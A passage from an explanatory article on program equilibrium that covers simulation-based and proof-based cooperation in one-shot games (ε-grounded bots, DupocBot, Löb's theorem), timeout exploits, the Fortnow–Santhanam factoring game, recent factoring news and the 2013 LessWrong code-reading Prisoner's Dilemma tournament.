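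The proof relies on programs using the shared random numbers. A program that used private random numbers could act differently in a simulation than in the real game. No general method can decide whether a program's output depends on its private numbers, so the equilibrium programs check whether it reads them at all, and punish it if it does. On AXRP, Oesterheld acknowledges that this rule may be too strict in games where players have a legitimate reason to use private random numbers, such as choosing a password.

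Players might each include a random seed in their program and combine the seeds by XOR to create a shared sequence, as in Fortnow's construction. But a seed of finite length can produce only finitely many sequences, so there is a last possible round. A program that recognised this round could rule out being in a simulation, and defect. Cooper and colleagues suggest that with long enough seeds, finding the last round would take too much computation for too little gain.

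Without shared randomness, the folk theorem fails. In one example, three pirates divide 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If some try to run off with the gold, the first two who do so, in numerical order, get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. But if two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9, whatever the third one does.

With shared randomness, full cooperation is an equilibrium, because two pirates can hold the third's payoff to 9. With private sequences, pirate 1 can submit a program that defects if the number just after the first one below ε is less than 3/4. Each opponent's program gives its own sequence to all its simulations, so they all reach the same number. With probability 1/4, an opponent's simulations show only cooperation, so the opponent cooperates, whatever pirate 1 does in the real game.

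Each opponent detects the deviation at most 3/4 of the time, independently of the other. If each hires a lawyer whenever it detects the deviation, both hire one only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 gets 10.75 on average. If they defect instead, pirate 1 gets about 10.66. Either way, pirate 1 does better than by cooperating.

Other ways of simulating don't solve this problem. Cooper and colleagues consider all programs that halt reliably and use their opponents' code only by running it. Each program can detect only defections that occur at a lower depth than its own. Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches or exceeds at least 3/4 of the time, and suppose it defects from depth t on. To deter this, pirate 2's program must reach depth t + 1 at least 3/4 of the time. But pirate 2 could then defect from depth t + 1 on, so pirate 1's program would have to reach depth t + 2 just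 as often, which contradicts the definition of t.

Private randomness is enough if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here has this form, since cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. So average payoffs don't depend on whether the players' random choices match.

In some other games, simulating more than once helps. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 then returns $4 or keeps everything. If player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4, player 2 does best by keeping everything a quarter of the time, for an average of $2.25. If the program runs two independent simulations and requires both to return $4, player 2 does best by always returning it, and gets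 $2. These simulations always halt because player 2's program doesn't simulate anyone.

### What a charge for each step would do

These results ignore the time and resources that computation takes. Cooper and colleagues also assume that a program can instantly check whether a random number is below ε, although comparing the digits could take arbitrarily long. Their programs halt with probability 1, but unless T is limited, no deadline is long enough to guarantee that they finish in time.

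Any charge for computation, however small, would break the equilibrium of two ε-grounded programs. Suppose each simulation in the chain costs 0.01. With ε at 0.05, each player pays 0.19 on average and gets 2.81. A player who switches to a program that always cooperates pays nothing and gets 3, because the opponent's simulation still shows cooperation. But then the other player can get 4 by always defecting.

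The same thing happens in the game with $3. If player 2's program always returns the money, player 1 saves the cost of two simulations by sending it unconditionally, and player 2 can then keep everything.

The ε-grounded program, unlike the exact-copy program, doesn't respond to changes in the opponent's text, so it can't detect that an opponent has stopped simulating. On AXRP, Oesterheld mentions adding a check that defects against opponents that never read the other program's code, but calls such additions unsatisfying tricks. An opponent might pass the check by including code that it hardly ever runs.

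If each step reduces the payoff only slightly, the temptation to stop simulating may not matter in practice. At Fortnow's suggested discount of about 10⁻¹² per step, a player in a chain of 20 levels that take 10,000 steps each would gain less than a millionth of a point by no longer simulating. Fortnow's equilibrium programs avoid even this temptation by comparing texts first and simulating only after a deviation.

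## Writing a program that searches for short proofs

A proof-based program can sometimes prove what its opponent will do without running it, so it doesn't have to wait for the opponent to finish, as a simulating program does. Two proof-based programs can cooperate without random stopping or shared random numbers.

### Cooperating only on proof

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches every text up to a length limit of k symbols for a valid proof that the opponent cooperates with DupocBot. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* calls the same program FairBot.

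If the proof system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot at any budget. A player facing DupocBot therefore gets 3 by cooperating in a way that DupocBot can prove, and at most 1 otherwise. If two DupocBots cooperate with each other, they form a program equilibrium.

DupocBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates once k is large enough for the short proof that the program cooperates. It defects against a program that always defects, whatever the value of k, because no proof of any length shows that such a program cooperates.

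### Why two copies seem bound to defect

When two DupocBots play each other, each searches for a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates only if it finds one. The ε-grounded program sometimes cooperates outright, which ends the chain of simulations, but DupocBot never cooperates without a proof. A proof of cooperation would apparently have to show that one copy finds a proof that the other finds a proof, and so on without end. No such proof fits within k symbols, so both searches should fail and both programs should defect.

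Most people reason this way. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty during several talks. After discussing it in small groups for about five minutes, around 95% predicted defection.

The prediction is wrong when k is large. If a short proof of cooperation exists, both programs cooperate and the proof is correct. If none exists, both defect. The programs' code seems consistent with either outcome, but a theorem from logic determines which one occurs.

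### Löb's theorem

Logicians can encode proofs as numbers, so Peano Arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs. Let □φ be the statement "φ has a proof in Peano Arithmetic". Martin Löb proved the following in 1955:

If Peano Arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

The implication □φ → φ means that φ is true if it has a proof. Anyone who trusts Peano Arithmetic believes this for every φ, but by Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can prove the implication only when it can prove φ itself.

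For example, if φ is "0 = 1", the implication amounts to the claim that Peano Arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction. If Peano Arithmetic could prove this, it could also prove that 0 = 1. So if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Levine applies Löb's theorem to two programs that search for proofs of any length. Let φ be "both programs cooperate". If φ has a proof, each program eventually finds the proof it needs and cooperates. Peano Arithmetic can verify this from the code, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem it proves φ, so both programs cooperate.

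Without a limit, however, these programs would search forever against an opponent that always defects.

### A version for proofs of limited length

Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*, extended the theorem to proof systems with limited resources. Let □ₙφ mean that φ has a proof of at most n symbols. Let p(k) be a statement about a whole number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If the proof system proves

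□_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k,

then there is some number k̂ such that it also proves p(k) for every k above k̂.

How fast f must grow depends on how long a proof the system needs to show that another proof is valid. Suppose that whenever a statement has a proof of n symbols, the system can prove this fact in E(n) symbols. Then f(k) must eventually exceed every multiple of E(c log k), for every constant c. The logarithm appears because writing k takes about log k digits. If E(n) is a fixed multiple of n, as Critch expects for practical proof systems, f only has to outgrow every multiple of log k. For two DupocBots, f(k) is k, which easily meets this condition.

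Duclaux and colleagues specified a proof system based on Peano Arithmetic and proved that a polynomial of degree 16 is enough for E, rather than assuming that E is linear. The theorem still holds, because k eventually outgrows any power of log k. But k overtakes even (log₂ k)¹⁶ only at about 3 × 10³², so this bound alone would guarantee cooperation only for enormous budgets.

### Why two copies cooperate

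The proof uses three facts about proof lengths:

- Combining: a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A together give a proof of B, whose length is the sum of theirs plus a constant.
- Specialising: if the system proves a general statement in N symbols, it can prove the statement for a particular k in about 2N + log₂ k symbols, plus a constant.
- Checking: if A has a proof of n symbols, the system can prove that it does in E(n) symbols.

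To keep the example simple, let E(n) be 100n, and let p(k) be "two DupocBots with budget k cooperate with each other".

1. Construct a sentence Ψ(k) that means "if Ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols, then p(k)". A sentence can refer to itself in this way by the diagonal lemma, which is the logical counterpart of quining.
2. Suppose that Ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols. By checking, the system can prove that it does in 100√k symbols. Combining this with the proof of Ψ(k) gives a proof of p(k). Its length is about 101√k, plus a multiple of log k, which is less than k when k is large.
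3. Each DupocBot then finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. This shows that if Ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols, then p(k) is true, which is exactly what Ψ(k) means. So steps 2 and 3 prove Ψ(k) for all large k, in some number of symbols N that does not depend on k.
4. By specialising, Ψ(k) has a proof of about 2N + log₂ k symbols for any particular large k. Once k is large enough, this is less than √k. So Ψ(k) does have a short proof, and by step 3 both programs cooperate.

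Suppose k is a trillion, so √k is a million, and N is 100,000. The proof of p(k) in step 2 takes about 101 million symbols, far below a trillion, and the proof of Ψ(k) in step 4 takes about 200,000, well below a million.

The argument avoids the endless chain because it depends only on whether a proof exists. The only fact it uses about the programs is that each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. So extra spaces or a different programming language make no difference, as long as the system can still prove this fact.

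A player would not do better with a program that finds the proof and then defects at the last moment. Since that program defects, a sound system cannot prove that it cooperates, so DupocBot would defect against it.

### How large the budget must be

Nobody has calculated the threshold k̂ for a specific proof system. Critch's theorem and the formal proof by Duclaux and colleagues show only that it exists. Levine lists calculating it as an open problem and suggests starting with two particular programs in a weak proof system and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

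If k is too small for any useful proof, two DupocBots defect and get 1 each. Whatever their budgets, one never cooperates while the other defects, because no opponent can exploit a DupocBot. A player who chooses too small a budget therefore risks only missing out on cooperation.

The programs can cooperate even if their budgets differ. Suppose one has a budget of k and the other 2k. If some proof of at most k/2 symbols shows that both cooperate, then for large k each program can derive within its budget that its opponent cooperates. Critch's theorem applies with f(k) = k/2, so the two cooperate once k is large enough.

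A program with a much smaller budget than its opponent may be unable to write the statement it needs to prove, because a proof about an opponent must identify the opponent, including its budget. This can happen if the program can use only 1,000 symbols and the opponent's budget is a number with 2,000 digits.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* solves this by letting each program search for longer proofs against longer opponents. The limit is k + G(ℓ) symbols, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's text. If E is linear, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough, which adds 7 million symbols for an opponent of 1,000 characters. Any two programs that cooperate when they find such a proof will cooperate with each other if both values of k are above some threshold, however far apart those values are.

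### When the same argument leads to defection

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is DupocBot with the two actions swapped. Two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems friendlier than DupocBot because it never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. A short proof that both defect would make both defect, so Critch's theorem applies to "both defect" just as it applies to "both cooperate" for DupocBot. With very small budgets, neither CupodBot finds a proof, so both cooperate and each gets a payoff of 3, compared with 1 when the budgets are large.

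Even researchers in the field have misjudged the theorem's consequences. Critch and colleagues described a program, DIMCID, that defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They said, as an easy example, that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID defects against every opponent if its budget is large enough. In logic, a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. A short proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove the conditional it looks for, and finding that proof would make DIMCID defect. Critch's theorem applies to statements that a short proof would make true, so the system proves "DIMCID defects" whatever the opponent does.

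### Failed searches that no short proof can confirm

Some statements about programs are true only because a search fails. Duclaux and colleagues showed in 2026 that such a statement may have no proof within the budget of the failed search.

If a particular search with budget k fails, the system can prove that it fails by checking that none of the finitely many texts of up to k symbols is the required proof. But that proof of failure may itself need more than k symbols.

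To show this, Duclaux and colleagues describe a program called AntiBot. When it plays against itself, it searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would have to defect, because the proof system is sound, but finding the proof would also make it cooperate. This is a contradiction, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. "AntiBot defects" is therefore true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer.

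AntiBot is a program version of a sentence that means "I have no proof of length at most m". *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) describes this sentence as the counterpart of Gödel's sentence when proofs have limited length.

AntiBot's action is fixed and provable, but a player with a budget of k symbols cannot prove what it is, even with AntiBot's full code. No transparency map hides anything from this player, so its information is partial only because of the budget.

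### An opponent that cooperates because its search failed

CupodTrollBot, another program in the paper, cooperates with every opponent except CupodBot. It searches for a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent's text is identical to CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates.

Against DupocBot, CupodTrollBot's search fails at every budget because the texts differ, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot needs a proof, at most k symbols long, that CupodTrollBot's search fails. If such a proof exists, each player gets 3. If not, DupocBot defects, its player gets 4, and CupodTrollBot's player gets 0.

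It is easy to prove that the two texts differ, but harder to prove that the system has no short proof that they are identical. Such a proof, combined with the proof that they differ, would give a contradiction, so it is enough to show that the system cannot prove a contradiction in about k symbols.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that DupocBot cannot avoid this requirement. If the system could prove a contradiction, it could prove anything in a few more symbols, including that the texts are identical. A proof that CupodTrollBot's search fails therefore also gives a proof that the system cannot derive a contradiction in slightly fewer than k symbols. So if DupocBot's proof fits within its budget, the system can prove, in about k symbols, that no proof of up to about k symbols leads to a contradiction.

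### How long a proof of limited consistency must be

Let Con(n) be the statement that a proof system has no contradiction of at most n symbols. Checking every text of that length would take a number of steps exponential in n, but much shorter proofs exist. The main known bounds on the shortest proof of Con(n) in the system itself are:

| Length of the shortest proof | Where the bound holds |
|---|---|
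| At least n^ε, for some ε > 0 | Peano Arithmetic and many similar systems |
| At least a multiple of n/log² n | Systems with an additional rule for naming objects, Rosser's C-rule |
| At most a polynomial in n | Peano Arithmetic and many similar systems |
| At most a multiple of n | Systems with the C-rule, finitely many axioms and the ability to encode sequences |

Harvey Friedman proved the n^ε bound in unpublished work of 1979, and Pavel Pudlák published such a bound in 1986. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) gives the n^ε bound and Pudlák's polynomial bound for Peano Arithmetic, and *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) notes that the polynomial bound holds for a large class of theories. The two bounds involving the C-rule appear in Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016).

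These bounds don't settle DupocBot's match with CupodTrollBot. Even a proof of 5n symbols would be too long, because DupocBot needs one of about n symbols. The linear upper bound also doesn't apply to Peano Arithmetic, which has infinitely many axioms.

The polynomial bound suggests that a much larger budget would solve the problem when only one program has to prove that the other's search failed. If a proof of Con(n) took n² symbols, for instance, a DupocBot with a budget slightly over a million could prove that a search with a budget of 1,000 had failed. This doesn't work when each program has to prove that the other's search failed, because each would need a much larger budget than the other.

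PrudentBot, which LaVictoire and colleagues designed for unlimited searches, runs into this problem. It cooperates only if it finds proofs both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against an always-defect program. The second requirement lets it exploit unconditional cooperators, earning 4 instead of 3. But DupocBot defects against an always-defect program only because its search fails, so to cooperate with DupocBot, PrudentBot has to prove that the search fails.

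In the unlimited version, PrudentBot makes this check with the added axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. With that axiom, each Con(n) for Peano Arithmetic has a proof of about log n symbols. The programs of Duclaux and colleagues all use the same proof system, which cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Duclaux and colleagues constructed a PrudentBot with a limited budget, but it cooperates with itself and with DupocBot only if the necessary proofs fit within that budget. If they don't, both programs in each match defect.

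### A match in which both searches fail

Duclaux and colleagues settled the outcome of the match between DupocBot and CupodBot. Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. They noted that the programs are not exactly symmetric, because a proof checker may treat the symbols for the two actions differently.

Duclaux and colleagues designed their proof system to remove this difference. It has one constant for each action. One equals 0 and the other equals 1, but no axiom determines which is which, so swapping the two constants throughout any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

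Suppose DupocBot plays a and CupodBot plays b when they face each other. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout both programs turns each program into the other and reverses what each plays. The original DupocBot thus becomes CupodBot and plays the opposite of a. CupodBot plays b against DupocBot, so b must be the opposite of a. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates.

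DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Both statements are true, but neither program finds its proof at any budget. DupocBot's player gets 4 and CupodBot's player gets nothing. The symmetry argument might fail in a proof system that treats the two actions differently.

### Checking the results by computer

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, as the DIMCID example shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote their proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, and AI agents wrote most of the code in about two months.

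About 96,000 of the lines prove the bound on E(n) that Critch had assumed, so the cooperation of two DupocBots is now an unconditional theorem for this proof system. Levine mentions a repair to Critch's original cooperation argument, but with the Lean proof, the result no longer depends on the original version.

A reader still has to check that the ten basic definitions, such as those of a program and the length of a proof, express what the researchers intended. The code also settles 69 of the 78 matches between twelve programs, including each program's match with itself, and shows how the other nine depend on the open question about proof lengths.

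### Equilibria and populations with eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues used these outcomes to study the library of eight programs described earlier, assuming that each program knows exactly which opponent it faces and that players may choose their programs at random. If DupocBot cannot find the proofs it needs against DBot and EBot, there are three groups of equilibria. Both players always cooperate in the first group and always defect in the second. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which both cooperate with probability 11/18.

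DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player chooses it with probability at least 1/9. At that minimum, a player chooses CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and TitForTatBot with probability 2/9. With the payoffs used here, an opponent that always defects then gets

(2/3) × 4 + (1/3) × 1 = 3,

which is no more than it would get by cooperating. OBot, which exploits TitForTatBot, also gets exactly 3. Any less DupocBot would make at least one of these deviations profitable.

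The researchers ran the population simulation described earlier from 1,000 random starting points to find out which equilibrium a population would reach. They did this for both possible answers to the question about DupocBot's proofs.

| | DupocBot can't find the proofs | DupocBot finds the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs of DupocBot against DBot or EBot | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Groups of equilibria | 3 | 5 |
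| Populations that reached full cooperation | 100% | 95.9% |

In the second case, the other 41 populations were still defecting when the simulations ended, because DupocBot was spreading very slowly. One likely reason is that when DupocBot can find the proofs, it no longer exploits DBot and EBot, so it earns less while those programs are common.

Cooperation also depends on which programs are available. When the researchers added CupodTrollBot and a similar program that defects only against DupocBot, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation, assuming DupocBot can't find the disputed proofs. The second program cooperates even with programs that always defect, which gives those programs an advantage over DupocBot.

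These simulations give every program the same budget and deduct nothing from players' payoffs for searching. If searching lowered a player's payoff, DupocBot would share a weakness of the ε-grounded program, because the player could avoid that loss by switching to a program that always cooperates.

### Finding the proof in practice

Searching every text of up to k symbols is infeasible unless k is very small. Duclaux and colleagues proved what the searches would return without running them.

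Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs first try a ready-made proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. The opponent's programmer could supply this proof, or an automated prover could look for it using much better methods than trying every text. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots using such a prover could cooperate on an ordinary computer, and leave this as an open problem. They expect that allowing the programs to differ more would make verification slower.

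Trying likely proofs first speeds up only the searches that succeed. Against a program that always defects, DupocBot would still have to check every text of up to k symbols before defecting, so a practical version has to give up early. Giving up early is safe because the program still cooperates only when it has a proof. But the argument that two copies cooperate assumes that each will find a proof of up to k symbols if one exists. A program that checks only a few supplied texts may miss such a proof, so its programmer would need a new argument to show that it cooperates with itself.

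The Lean work is some evidence that automated provers can help. AI agents found many of the proofs about pairs of programs, and later proofs can now use the general theorems. But the programs in the library are only a few lines long, and the researchers did not face a game's time limit.

DupocBot also defects against cooperative opponents whose code is too complicated for it to analyse. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage because it rewards programmers for making cooperation easy to verify. The reward is useful only if programmers can simplify their code or supply a proof. Otherwise, a player whose program is complicated for good reasons gets nothing for cooperating. The same happens to a player who submits CupodTrollBot if no short proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that a large gap remains between their small programs and large neural networks.

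## Responding to opponents that are slow or hard to predict on purpose

A program with a budget needs a rule for what to do when the budget runs out. BudgetBot and DupocBot both defect in that case. The opponent's programmer can often read this rule in the source code and write a slow program to exploit it.

### What each timeout rule rewards

Suppose player 1's program simulates the opponent and copies its action if the simulation finishes in time. The table shows the payoffs under two timeout rules, with player 1's payoff listed first.

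| Player 2's program | Player 1's program cooperates after a timeout | Player 1's program defects after a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes in time and cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Finishes in time and defects | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Times out and cooperates | 3, 3 | 4, 0 |
| Times out and defects | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |

If player 1's program cooperates after a timeout, player 2 does best by stalling and then defecting, which earns 4, compared with 3 for cooperating in time and 1 for defecting in time. The programmer only has to add a loop that wastes time.

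If player 1's program defects after a timeout, stalling gains nothing, but an honest program that is too slow gets 0 for cooperating. Its programmer could get 3 by making it fast enough to read. A programmer who can't do this can get at most 1, by defecting, so speeding up a cooperative program gains up to 2 points.

Player 1 can compromise by cooperating with probability s after a timeout. A slow program that defects then earns 1 + 3s on average. If s is at most 2/3, this is no more than the 3 from cooperating in time, so the leniency gives no one a reason to write a slow program. When s is 2/3, a slow program that cooperates earns 2 on average, instead of the 0 it would earn if player 1 always defected after a timeout. A slow program still earns 1 more on average by defecting than by cooperating, because player 1's program responds to both in the same way.

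If computation time is discounted, player 1's program could keep simulating its opponent until the opponent no longer gains by stalling. But as with Fortnow's punishing program, simulating that many steps would reduce player 1's own payoff to a small fraction of its value.

### Why beliefs about the opponent do not settle the rule

If the opponent will cooperate with probability p whatever the player does, defecting after a timeout is better by 1 than cooperating, even if p is 99%.

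Cooperating after a timeout can be worthwhile only if the program's timeout rule affects what opponents do. Suppose a fraction p of slow opponents read the rule and cooperate only if the rule is to cooperate, while the rest always defect. Against these opponents, the cooperative rule earns 3p on average and the defecting rule earns 1, so the cooperative rule is better if p is more than one third, the same probability as in the first updating example.

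The player has to choose a policy before the game by comparing how opponents would respond to each one. By the time the simulation has run out of time, the opponent's programmer has already responded to the policy, and defecting is always the best reply to the opponent's action. A program that reconsidered at that point would defect, and opponents could see this in its code.

The fraction p can also change once programmers know the policy. In that updating example, 12 conditional cooperators and 24 defectors time out, while 16 defectors finish in time. If the player's program cooperates after a timeout, those 16 can earn 4 instead of 1 by slowing down. Conditional cooperators would then make up 12 of the 52 slow opponents. Against those 52, the cooperative rule would earn 0.69 on average, compared with 1 for the defecting rule. Data on past timeouts can therefore mislead a player who is about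 to publish a new rule.

### A puzzle that is quick to set and slow to solve

A program that stalls also uses up its own time, so a player would do better with a puzzle that takes little time to set and a long time to solve. The factoring game of Fortnow and Santhanam, mentioned earlier, is built on such a puzzle. If Bob finds the prime factors of Alice's number, he gets 2 and she gets 1. Otherwise, she gets 2 and he gets 1.

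Each step of computation reduces Alice's payoff by a fraction ε and Bob's by a fraction δ. As before, a faster computer means a smaller discount per step. Fortnow and Santhanam set δ = ε^c, where c > 1 measures how much more powerful Bob's computer is than Alice's.

For example, let ε be 10⁻⁶ and c be 2, so δ is 10⁻¹². In the equilibrium where Alice wins, she picks a random number that is (1/ε)/log(1/ε) binary digits long. With base-2 logarithms, this is a million divided by about 20, or about 50,000 digits. If each digit takes her one step, she loses about 5% of her payoff and gets 1.90.

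Bob gets 1 if he gives up immediately. If he finds the factors after t steps, he gets about 2e^(−t/10¹²), which is more than 1 only if t is less than 693 billion, or about 280 times the square of the number of digits. If factoring such a number takes longer, his best choice is to give up immediately.

If Bob can factor quickly, Alice can't protect herself by choosing a much longer number. Writing more than a million digits would leave her with at most 2/e, or about 0.74, even if she won, while she can get almost 1 by writing a small number and losing immediately.

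Fortnow and Santhanam analyse the limit as both discounts approach zero. In what they call a uniform equilibrium, neither player can gain in this limit by switching to another program. They prove two main results:

- Suppose that for every method Alice can use to pick numbers in linear time, Bob has an algorithm that factors almost all of them in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the number's length. Then for every large enough c, Bob wins in every uniform equilibrium.
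- Suppose that Alice can pick numbers in linear time by some method for which every polynomial-time algorithm fails on almost all of them, at all large lengths. Then for every c above 1, there is a uniform equilibrium where Alice wins.

They describe this as an equivalence between Alice winning and factoring being hard on average, but the conditions for the two results are not exact opposites. If the best algorithm could factor half of the numbers produced by Alice's hardest method, neither result would apply.

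Even when factoring is hard, another equilibrium exists in which Bob wins. Alice submits the number 2, and Bob submits a program that factors any number by brute force, however long it takes. Fortnow and Santhanam call this equilibrium spurious because Bob's threat is not credible, since he would rather give up than factor a long number. This objection is weaker in a program game, where Alice could read Bob's code and see that his program never gives up.

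Alice's win also depends on which programs Bob may use. If he can choose a new program each time the discounts change, he can store a table of every number she might pick, along with its factors. Looking up the answer takes little time, so he wins even if factoring is hard. The table could need 2^50,000 entries for numbers with 50,000 binary digits, but the model penalizes Bob only for the time he uses, not for the size of his program.

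### What a program can hide when its code is public

Alice's program can give Bob a hard factoring problem because it does not have to solve the problem itself. But a deterministic program in a program game has to compute its action from its own code and the opponent's, and a reader with enough time can do the same. To hide the action from such a reader, the program needs information that is not in its code, such as the random password in the password game.

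A program can still hide how it would treat other opponents. Suppose its text contains a number N with 50,000 binary digits, and it defects against any program whose text includes the prime factors of N and cooperates with all others. It finishes quickly because checking a multiplication is easy, so a player can simulate it against any particular opponent. But to find out which texts would make it defect, the player has to factor N.

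Friends of the programmer could use the reverse rule, under which the program cooperates only with texts containing the factors, to recognize each other's programs. Other programmers could read the test but couldn't pass it until someone published a text containing the factors.

### New results on factoring

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard on average, and several results in 2026 are relevant to this assumption. In November, remarks by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about unpublished work on codebreaking started rumours that an AI company had found a polynomial-time method for factoring. According to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026), Aaronson rejected this claim but said AI companies may hold other results that affect security standards.

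The published advances do not make factoring easy in the sense the theorem requires. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) describes six AI-generated papers from Google that prove the running time of an existing method, the number field sieve, without unproven assumptions. The papers don't speed up the method, and its running time still grows faster than any fixed power of the number's length.

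*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents reduced the cost of attacking an old form of encryption based on factoring, but that keys of 2,048 binary digits or more remain secure. In September, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to help factor a number with 270 decimal digits, or about 900 binary digits, compared with 50,000 binary digits in the example above. *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) attributes this result to coordinating computing capacity, not to a new algorithm.

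OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Fortnow discussed in his October 2026 blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation*, doesn't settle the question either. The hypothesis said that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT can still take more than polynomial time, as the number field sieve does for factoring. Programmers can translate factoring into 3-SAT, but that doesn't turn such an algorithm into a polynomial-time method for factoring.

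A more serious reason for doubt appeared on December 5, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Ferris (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI confirm weaknesses in internet crypto* that both companies are withholding the details. The weaknesses could concern factoring or another problem, such as the discrete logarithm. Factoring is therefore now a less secure example of a hard problem, although no published result shows that it is easy.

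Even a polynomial-time factoring method would not always let Bob win. If the fastest method took n⁵ steps for a number with n digits, Alice would still win in some equilibrium when c is 2, because Bob can take only slightly more than n² steps. Fortnow and Santhanam also note that their argument works for any function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. If factoring turns out to be easy, Alice could use another such function. The joint statement says that the new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, do not share the weaknesses.

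### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, AlexMennen, a user of the forum LessWrong, ran a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between programs that could read each other's code. Each of the 21 programs played every other program once. A program that failed to answer within 10 seconds got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector.

With the payoffs used here, a program that gives no answer gets 3 points against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, in each case 1 less than it would get by defecting. A player also gains nothing by making an opponent time out instead of defect. The rule therefore removes the usual reasons to stall, as long as players care only about their own points.

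But the players were competing for first place, so they could also benefit from lowering other players' scores. A participant called Quinn wrote a program that waited 9 seconds and then defected against almost everyone. An opponent that simulated it twice would need 18 seconds and run out of time. Quinn explained in the comments on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) that such opponents would probably defect anyway, so making them time out would reduce their score from 1 to 0 without changing Quinn's.

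The top three programs in the single official run ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. A participant then ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores:

| Programmer | What the program did | Official score | Average in 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Usually waited 9 seconds, then defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Defected in every official match | 34 | 36.15 |
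| Margaret Sy | Defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | Simulated its opponents | 34 | 34.37 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defected at random half the time | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | Defected at random half the time | 38 | 32.03 |

Luck explains much of the official ranking. Margaret Sy's winning program cooperated only once in its 20 official matches, although on average it would cooperate about four times. The chance of it cooperating so rarely was about 7%. Three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 in the official run, but their averages in the reruns differed by less than 0.1.

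Quinn's program had the best average, but stalling explains little of its success. Selbram's program apparently did not stall, and it averaged only 0.93 points less over 20 matches. Making an opponent time out doesn't add to the staller's score, and it may even have lowered Quinn's, because one program that timed out against Quinn's program cooperated with selbram's.

Quinn's lead more likely came from passing a simple test. Quinn's program cooperated at once with the three programs that always cooperated. The tournament announcement included a sample program that checks whether its opponent cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and cooperates if it does. Some entries ran similar tests. Quinn's program could pass such a test in a simulation and then defect in the real match.

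### Which timeouts are suspicious

Several of the simulating programs in 2013 set a timer and defected if a simulation took too long. One reader, who did not enter, suggested first simulating the opponent against several programs that always defect. If the opponent was slow even against these, the reader's program would defect. If the opponent was slow only against a program that simulates others, the reader's program might cooperate.

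An honest program can have a good reason to be slow against a complicated opponent. The ε-grounded Fair Bot, for example, answers quickly against a program that always defects but may run a long chain of simulations against one that copies its opponent. If a program is slow against both, that is stronger evidence that it is stalling deliberately.

But a programmer who reads this rule can get around it by writing a defector that stalls only when the other program is complicated. Using different rules for different tests reduces the harm to honest programs, but doesn't prevent exploitation by someone who knows the rules.

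### The 2014 tournament

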